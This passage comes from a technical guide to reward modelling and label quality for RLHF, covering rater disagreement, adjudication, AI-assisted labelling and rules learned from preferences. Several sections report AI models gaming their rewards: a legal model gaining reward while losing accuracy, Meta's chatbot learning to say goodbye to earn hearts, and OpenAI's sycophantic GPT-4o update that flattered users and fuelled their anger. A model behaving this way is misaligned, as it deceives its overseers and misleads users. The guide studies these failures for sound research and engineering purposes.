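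How far a team can safely push depends on how many comparisons it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model of training, that the gain can't exceed roughly

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(pM))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K above ln(pM) adds risk without any gain. If every comparison is relevant (p = 1), ln(pM) is 6.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 100,000, so 100 times as much data raises the upper limit on the gain by only 29%.

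The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. But as in Gao and colleagues' work, a single model produced all the labels, so these experiments show what happens when data is limited or noisy, but not when raters want different things.

Choi and colleagues offer a test for a team's own raters. Several people rate about 300 answers, and the reward model scores the same answers. The expected gain in human ratings for a small KL divergence d is then

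gain ≈ A × √d + B × d

A measures how strongly human ratings rise with the reward, and B shows whether the gain levels off among the highest-scoring answers. With A = 0.5 and B = −0.4, the gain is 0.046 at d = 0.01 and 0.118 at d = 0.10. Two reward models can agree with people equally well on average but differ in B, which matters because optimization mostly uses the top of the scale. Choi and colleagues checked the forecast only up to d = 0.10. That is very gentle optimization, since picking the better-scored of two random answers gives a d of about 0.19. In a small trial with real training, the gain was about half the ideal figure. The test is therefore better at rejecting a bad reward, when A is near or below zero, than at choosing when to stop.

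Some rewards fail almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger test of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The measured drift was below 0.01 at step 45, so a limit on drift would have given no warning. Such figures are often averages per token, however, so this one may not be comparable with the ones above.

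Reward models can learn odd preferences from their data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Retraining on fresh human judgements helps, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round brings a smaller improvement. The survey also describes judges that reason before grading. They did better than simpler judges on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a model was trained against them.

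### Rewards from users' reactions

Companies with many users can learn from clicks instead of hiring raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart reaction in its Meta AI chatbot. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts.

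They then trained three versions of a chatbot with fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every reply to a confused user. Users originally left hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, alongside about 2,100 more goodbyes.

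The 0.95 correlation didn't prevent this because none of the ten earlier versions had been trained on the heart reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high enough, instead of adding the scores together. They left that for future work and settled for a lower weight.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with the same kind of signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they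 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than an honest one, and each of three new signals scores it 0.3 higher. If we add only one of these signals, at 15% of the total weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.125. If we add all three at 15% each, the flattering answer leads by 0.45 × 0.3 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.025. With GRPO, even a lead that small is enough to produce large advantages.

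OpenAI tested the update before release and missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers.

OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether or not it has improved, so the trial couldn't work as an independent check. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only the user's immediate reaction, so praise for a bad plan can earn one even if the user regrets it a month later.

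OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before release and says it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Its explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes.

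### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can predict the spread of people's judgements of an answer instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict either a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, or the share of raters who would give it each score from 1 to 5. They tested whether each model picked the answer that people preferred, and whether it could identify pairs of answers that strongly divided raters. On the second test, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

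| Reward model | Preferred answer, MultiPref | Split pairs, MultiPref | Preferred answer, HelpSteer2 | Split pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Share giving each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Predicting the spread reduced accuracy little or not at all, but at 0.65 it is still a weak detector of split pairs. It could help a team choose which questions to review by hand or leave out of training, but it would miss many split pairs if used alone.

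A mean and a standard deviation also describe raters poorly when they split into two opposing groups. If half the raters score an answer 1 and half score it 5, the mean is 3, which nobody chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model whose predictions can have several peaks, and finds that predictions with several peaks are more common on examples where people disagree more.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices the same. The paper's solution is to add two yes-or-no labels per answer, such as "is it acceptable?" and "is it excellent?" Suppose those thresholds are at 0 and 1 on the quality scale and opinions follow a normal curve. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable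 and 50% find it excellent, the curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 60% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is about 4, so the second answer is far more divisive. Fang and colleagues got their extra labels from other reward models and language model judges, which is cheap but may not reflect how people divide.

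A team that already has a model trained on majority labels may not need to retrain it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) examines how people rate the severity of cyberbullying. It reports that adjusting such a model's predictions to match the share of raters who chose each label cut the Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.294 to about 0.144. Models trained on the full shares from the start scored about 0.156. The adjustment still needs some examples with labels from several raters.

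Reinforcement learning requires one number per answer, so someone still has to decide how to score answers that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, then tried a cautious rule that uses a score near the bottom of that range. They used a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested the reward models on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Their model did so 32.1% of the time when they used its average score, but only 13.4% with the cautious rule. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They tested only the reward models' choices, not a chatbot trained on them. The cautious rule also comes close to giving a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most, which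 makes sense for dangerous advice but could make creative writing bland.

For a labelling task, a team can train the model to predict how reviewers would split. Suppose 60% of reviewers would call a post harassment. If the reward is 1 for matching a randomly chosen reviewer, the model does best by always answering "harassment", which hides the disagreement. The team can instead train it to give a percentage and make the reward minus the squared error, counting each reviewer's label as 0 or 1. Answering 60% then gets an average reward of −0.24, while answering 100% gets −0.40. The model does best by giving the true share, and the team can decide separately what share justifies removing a post.

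### Choosing whose judgement counts

If a company is enforcing its own policy, the person responsible for the policy can settle disputed cases, and the other raters' views matter mainly as a sign that the policy is unclear. On other tasks, the people an answer affects may deserve more weight than their share of the raters would give them. In the Pell Grant example, the company could ask low-income students about financial aid and ignore everyone else's votes on that subject.

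Similarly, the team can choose a jury by deciding what mix of people should judge each kind of question. It then predicts how each juror would vote and uses the jury's verdict as the reward. Another option, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists it among several methods that take groups into account.

All of these need information about the raters, which teams often don't collect and may have privacy reasons not to. They also need enough raters from each group, and someone willing to defend the weights. A majority vote also weights the groups, by how many raters from each signed up for the work.

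### Separate models for separate groups

If people want different things, the team can train a reward model for each group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two answers alone can't reveal the groups. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. The team can tell these cases apart by asking each rater to rank at least three answers. Storing a rater's ID with every judgement should help too, since it shows which choices came from the same person.

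Tests with simulated raters can make grouping look easier than it is. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) used three groups of 20 simulated raters. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The real groups in Ali and colleagues' study were much less uniform. A team that splits its users by age or politics may end up with several reward models that each average over people who disagree.

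Splitting the data reduces how much each group can gain, but perhaps only modestly. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, dividing 10,000 comparisons equally among three groups lowers the upper limit on each group's gain by about 6% if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, and by about 13% if only 1% are relevant to a given prompt. Running the system may be a bigger burden. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a main language model drew on comments from six smaller models, each trained on texts with a particular perspective. A team running such a system has to maintain all of these models and work out which group each user belongs to.

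It is simpler to let users choose the length, format and tone of responses, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it was building a choice of default personalities. Accuracy and safety need a common standard for all users. If users who enjoy flattery got their own reward model, training on it would make the chatbot flatter them, and the problem wouldn't show up in their ratings.

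## Getting more reliable labels

A team should find out why its raters disagree before it pays for more ratings or builds a reward model for each group of users, because many disagreements have a cheaper fix.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

One way to get more reliable labels is to have raters explain each label in a sentence and judge the explanations later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and marked the ones that made sense.

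The annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations, or 11%. Removing labels that annotators had given but no longer supported raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69, although some of that rise is automatic because this step removes disputed labels. Each pair still had 1.28 labels on average, so some differences of opinion were real.

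The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or nearly 20 minutes of paid time per pair across the four of them. A team would therefore do this only for a sample of disputed items. The explanations help it choose a remedy:

| Cause | What the explanations show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater withdraws the label on a second look | Correct the label |
| Missing information | Raters assumed different facts | Add the facts to the question |
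| Unclear instructions | Raters read the same rule differently | Rewrite the rule |
| Different values | Raters understand each other's reasons and still disagree | Decide whose standard applies |

Written explanations also expose careless raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, asked for a written reason for 28% of choices in its main collection phase. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks, for reasons that included pasting in the same feedback repeatedly and apparently using AI to write it.

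Deleting disputed items makes a dataset more consistent, but it may remove the hard cases that the model most needs to learn. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output, and 23% because the criteria for judging were too vague or too specific.

### Changing the task

If raters lack information or read the question differently, the team can change the task. For tasks with subtle distinctions, OpenAI recommends a hierarchy of labels that domain experts have agreed on. A moderation team could replace "Is this harassment?" with three questions:

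- Does the post target a person?
- Does it threaten or insult them?
- Does an exception apply, such as quoting abuse in order to report it?

Splitting the task doesn't guarantee higher agreement. If two reviewers agree on each question 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all three only 86% of the time. But the team can see which question reviewers disagree on. If it is the exception, a few more examples in the instructions may be enough.

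If raters need context, such as the previous five messages, the model must get it too. Asking which of five rules a post breaks, if any, instead of whether it breaks any, cuts the chance of a lucky guess from one in two to one in six. When raters agree that a post is abusive but not on which rule it breaks, the team can reward the model for the broad label until the team has settled the specific one.

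### Instructions that set one standard

Instructions can ask raters for their own opinion or tell them to apply somebody else's rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first kind descriptive and the second prescriptive. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
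|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition did no better than asking raters for their personal opinions. Raters seem to have filled the gaps in the definition with their own views, so a team that writes one paragraph of instructions may be collecting opinions without realising it.

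A training reward usually needs prescriptive labels, because the model gets one number per answer and has to learn one standard from it. By the ceiling formula for two possible answers, a model could match a typical pair of raters about 97% of the time when raters were given the detailed guidelines, but only 87% when they were asked for their personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues also point out that disagreement is easier to act on when raters share a rule, because it means either that someone applied the guidelines wrongly or that the guidelines need work.

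Whoever writes the rule can still leave out minority views. Descriptive labels are better for finding out what users want, or which cases the guidelines need to settle. They are also the right choice if the model is meant to predict how people's opinions will divide. But representing a population's views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, which few teams can afford.

### Adjudication

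Annotators sometimes disagree even with good guidelines. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a typical procedure for handling this. Two annotators judge each item independently. If they disagree, they discuss the item based on the guidelines, not their own taste, and pass anything they can't settle to more senior staff. The researchers who corrected BIRD used a similar system. The work is slow, and annotators in *Cheems* completed only about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.

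Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of items, both are wrong on 4%, and they split on the other 32%. If an expert settles the splits and is right 95% of the time, the share of correct labels is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95 = 94.4%

Disputed items tend to be hard, so 95% accuracy may be optimistic. An expert who is right on 80% of them would bring the total to 89.6%. The expert also never sees the 4% of items on which both raters made the same mistake, unless the review includes some items the raters agreed on. The expert's reasons should be added to the guidelines, or raters will keep disagreeing about the same issues.

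### What extra votes buy

Instead of an expert, the team could use a majority vote. If each rater is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%. Five votes reach 94.2%, about the same as two raters and a good expert. If the team stops as soon as three raters give the same answer, the five-vote method takes about 3.6 votes per item on average. Adjudication is cheaper than this if an expert's judgement costs less than about five ordinary votes.

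Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose everyone misreads the instructions on the same 10% of items, and each rater is right 88.9% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but voting now helps much less:

| Votes | Independent errors | Everyone misreads 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |

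Adding more votes cannot raise the last column above 90%. On questions that most people get wrong, voting makes the labels less accurate. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

Majority votes by real raters can be much less accurate than the formula predicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers fact-checked 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five raters should be right about 90% of the time, but majority votes in the study, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right only 80.6% of the time.

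Raters also differ in the mistakes they make. One reviewer may miss a lot of harassment but never flag a harmless post, so a "harassment" vote from that reviewer should get extra weight. The Dawid–Skene method estimates these error patterns from the votes themselves. In simulations for a price-statistics task, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found the method six to seven points more accurate than a plain majority vote. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without deliberately bad annotators. The simulated votes were independent, so the simulations did not test how the method handles misunderstandings that raters share.

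### Experts, practice and tools

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee good labels. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to review code containing deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet they caught far fewer bugs than language models did. Some didn't know the software libraries involved.

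A team can measure what expertise adds before paying experts to label the whole dataset. One way is to copy the design of MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes in detail. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd workers judge every comparison. If the experts agree with each other much more than they agree with the crowd workers, they are probably applying knowledge that the crowd workers lack. If all four agree about equally often, the crowd workers may be good enough.

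Practice may matter as much as credentials. In a later round of the DeepMind study, individual raters working without AI help were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%. That gain was larger than the one from majority voting in the first round, though some of it could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

Better tools also help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators check preference data in three ways, then trained a reward model on each result. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks:

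| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and guidelines for judging that item | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also a strict protocol, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The researchers used a different subset of data for each method. Before the experiment, models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than that difference. Under the protocol, annotators had to search the web to check factual claims and run the code in programming answers. They could consult a language model but had to make the final decision themselves. In a related test, filtering the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points.

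### Using AI to help raters

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built an early version of this kind of help by training CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique other models' answers. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the model did by itself.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had found a problem. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the improved labels led to a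 better model. They warned that critics could also introduce consistent new biases, which would be worse for training than random errors.

Jain and colleagues studied which kinds of help mislead people. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict. It was 87.7% accurate overall, better than the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people.

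They then gave raters different parts of the AI's output for these difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A team should therefore **show raters the evidence without the AI's verdict**.

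Using the AI's labels where it was confident and the human majority on the other 280 sentences gave 89.3% accuracy overall, or 91.3% when the humans saw the evidence. At about five ratings per sentence and 15 ratings an hour, those 280 sentences take roughly 95 hours of work. Going from 87.7% to 91.3% adds about 69 correct labels, so each one takes nearly an hour and a half. The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

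Once raters had more practice, the evidence also stopped improving their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team that uses AI help should keep some raters unassisted and compare the two groups regularly.

*ACT as Human* (2025) recommends measuring the AI annotator's error rate before deciding how many labels people should check. If the AI mislabels 15% of items, people should check at least the 15% that look most suspicious, plus a buffer because some errors won't look suspicious. In the paper's experiments, a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap with fully correct labels on four of six datasets.

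### Checking steps instead of outcomes

Process supervision labels each step of an answer, while outcome supervision labels only the result. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that step-level labels have worked substantially better but are expensive, and are hard to define when nobody can say whether an intermediate step is correct. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that step-level labels can catch mistakes in the middle of an answer that still ends up right.

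The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a cheaper method called Math-Shepherd. After each step in a solution, a model writes several continuations, and the step's score is the share that reach the reference answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 but only one of eight after step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. But the method needs a correct reference answer, because a wrong one would give good steps low scores. According to the survey, automatic step labels can be worse than labels from people or language model judges, but it helps to keep only the labels on which different methods agree.

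The team also has to combine the step scores into a reward. Multiplying them penalises long answers, since three steps that each score 0.95 give 0.86 and ten give 0.60. *SPARE* (2025) found that reward models using the product or the lowest step score sometimes did worse than ones trained on outcomes alone. Using the last step's score worked best.

When a subjective task has been split into questions, each question can serve as a step. A reviewer could check whether the model identified the right sentence, applied the right rule and reached the right verdict. Raters' written reasons can also supply part of the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained reward models to write a critique before choosing between two answers. Both models tested did better when rewarded for the right choice and for a critique that resembled a human's than when rewarded for the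 choice alone.

### More labels or cleaner ones

Every extra vote on one item is a vote that the team can't spend on a new one. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared three ways of spending 12,000 annotations. Their targeted method labels 10,000 examples once and trains a model on them. It then picks the 1,000 examples whose labels the model finds hardest to fit, and buys two more votes on each. The scores below are averages over two or three models:

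| Task | 12,000 examples, one vote each | 4,000 examples, three votes each | Targeted relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Collecting three votes on every example did worst on every task. With raters who are right 80% of the time, 12,000 single votes give 9,600 correct labels, while three votes on each of 4,000 examples give about 3,600. Targeted relabelling did slightly better than single votes, but its gains of 0.1 to 0.7 points are small compared with the variation between runs. Relabelling randomly chosen examples did worse, so the targeting seems to matter. In a follow-up test on sentiment, the best split was 8,000 single labels and 2,000 relabelled examples.

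*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading votes across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets and settings tested. A second extra vote on an item improved predictions of the other raters' labels a little over a third as much as the first extra vote did. The paper claims this only for its own datasets. Goh and Mueller (2023) present ActiveLab, a method for choosing after each batch whether to relabel an old example or label a new one. They report that it needs far fewer annotations than many alternatives.

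The choice also depends on how much better the expensive labels are. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, assumed that a correct label costs $1 and an unreliable one, from a small language model, costs $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones. The table gives the best mix for each budget:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
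|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, if 90% of the labels are cheap ones, very roughly half the money goes to each kind. Stronger models needed fewer examples, and on another test GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the smallest set that OpenAI's service accepted. A team starting from a capable model should therefore lean towards fewer, better labels.

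Reinforcement fine-tuning probably shifts the balance further toward label quality. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Mallen and Belrose used supervised training, where a wrong label usually does less damage, and the BIRD corrections brought large gains. More data doesn't make up for poor quality in reward models either. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve their starting model, while about 290,000 checked ones were enough to beat the previous best open reward model, which was almost nine times larger.

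A team should get reliable labels for the test set first, because a perfect model would score only about 80% on labels that are 80% correct. With 3,000 judgements, it could collect five votes on each of 200 test items, using 1,000. It could then label 1,333 training items once and use the remaining 667 judgements to get two more votes on the 333 items whose labels look most doubtful. It can find these by sampling several answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning and checking where the model consistently contradicts the label. It should also recheck some random items, since this search can't find mistakes that the model shares with the raters.

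## Learning written criteria from labelled examples

Even reliable labels record only what people chose, not why. A reward model turns those choices into weights that nobody can read. Another option is to search for a short list of written rules that leads a language model judge to make the same choices as people. Experts can read, debate and correct such a list.

### From preferences to principles

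Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, gave an early statement of the problem. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from the judgements to the principles. Among all lists of at most n principles, they look for the one with the highest

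agreement = share of pairs on which a judge using the list picks the answer people picked

Nobody can try every possible list, so their algorithm generates candidates and tests them:

1. A language model sees two answers and the human choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
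3. A language model applies each principle separately to every pair, saying which answer it favours or that it doesn't apply.
4. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to recover people's choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

They tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people had each judged, using 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to check them. GPT-4o's choices already matched most of the human ones, so the principles didn't improve its accuracy. They then reversed every label to see whether the method could learn a standard that contradicted the model's default judgments. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a weak judge model may be unable to follow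 rules that contradict its default judgments.

The learned principles can also reveal undesirable biases in the labels. In two large preference datasets, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of human choices. In AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices to which it applied. A team that finds rules like these should recheck its labels before training on them.

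### One method, step by step

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B write criteria from batches of ten pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. They checked each criterion as soon as the model had written it.

For each pair, the model is given both answers and the human choice, and writes criteria that would explain the choice. A judge then uses the criteria to compare the two answers. If it picks the answer people preferred, the criteria go into a pool. If it doesn't, the model revises them and the judge tries again, up to ten times. The judge picked the preferred answer on 86.1% of pairs at the first attempt, and on 95.8% after revision.

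The pool soon contains many near-duplicates. To remove them, Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then look for a varied subset by maximising its coding rate:

coding rate = ½ × ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε² × m))

The columns of E are the embeddings, m is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which they set to 0.5. The determinant grows when the embeddings point in different directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion, whose embedding is at right angles to the first, raises the rate to 1.10, but adding a copy leaves it at 0.80. Because the formula divides by m, a redundant criterion can lower the rate. For example, adding a copy of one of two unrelated criteria reduces it from 1.10 to 1.07.

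The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops after two consecutive batches with almost no gain. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria in the list. A final step grouped the criteria under five themes, each with specific checks. For example, the theme "strict compliance with requirements" includes checks that the answer covers every sub-question and uses the requested format.

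With this list, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 74.37% without it. A reward model of the same size from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20%.

### Measuring a learned rule

Xie and colleagues measure each rule in three ways, using pairs that played no part in the search:

- Coverage is the share of pairs on which the rule favours one answer instead of calling a tie.
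- Precision is the share of those pairs on which it favours the right answer.
- Contribution is the accuracy of the whole list minus its accuracy without that rule.

Their five themes scored as follows:

| Theme | Coverage | Precision | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency with context | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 |
| Strict compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 |
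| Clarity and structure | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 |
| Full and coherent coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 |
| Fidelity to the story or context | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 |

A coin toss would have a precision of 50%, so no theme is reliable enough to use alone. The list works because the themes are wrong on different examples. Contribution is the most useful of the three measures for deciding what to cut, but it can mislead when rules overlap. If a list contains two versions of the same rule, removing either one changes little, so both seem useless, but removing both could make the list much worse. A team should therefore cut one rule at a time and measure again after each cut.

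Higher-scoring principles don't guarantee a much better list. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, improved the method of Findeis and colleagues by discarding weak principles early and rewriting middling ones after checking where they succeeded and failed. In an example they examined closely, the new principles covered more pairs and were moderately more accurate. But across three datasets and six sets of models, a judge using the full list improved only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

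### Rules from reasoning, and a model that writes rules

*AUTORULE*, by Wang and Xiong (2025), takes its rules from a model's reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had scored, and asked it to justify the preferred answer in each of 256 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates, which typically leaves 1% to 2% of the original rules. During GRPO training, a small language model checked which rules each answer met, and they added the share of rules met to the score from an ordinary reward model.

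After training, Llama-3-8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 16.8% for the best run without the rules. Wang and Xiong report this difference of 4.8 percentage points as a 28.6% relative improvement.

It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the rules. Wang and Xiong also told the checker to accept only concise answers, regardless of the rule, and rescaled the rule score to match the reward model's. In two versions without one or both of these additions, the win rates were 14.5% and 16.5%, below the 16.8% from training without any rules. Rules from the chains of reasoning did better than rules from DeepSeek-R1's final explanations, which gave a win rate of 19.7%.

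The checker was also somewhat inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong ran it 100 times on the same answer and rule with random sampling, it gave its more common verdict about 84% of the time on average. They turned off random sampling during training, which hides the inconsistency.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, present a method called Rubric-ARM, which trains one model to write a new rubric for every question and another to judge answers with it. Both start from Qwen3-8B and learn the basics from example rubrics and judgements. Training then alternates between them:

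- With the rubric writer fixed, the judge earns a reward for picking the answer that the dataset prefers and for addressing every criterion.
- With the judge fixed, the writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.

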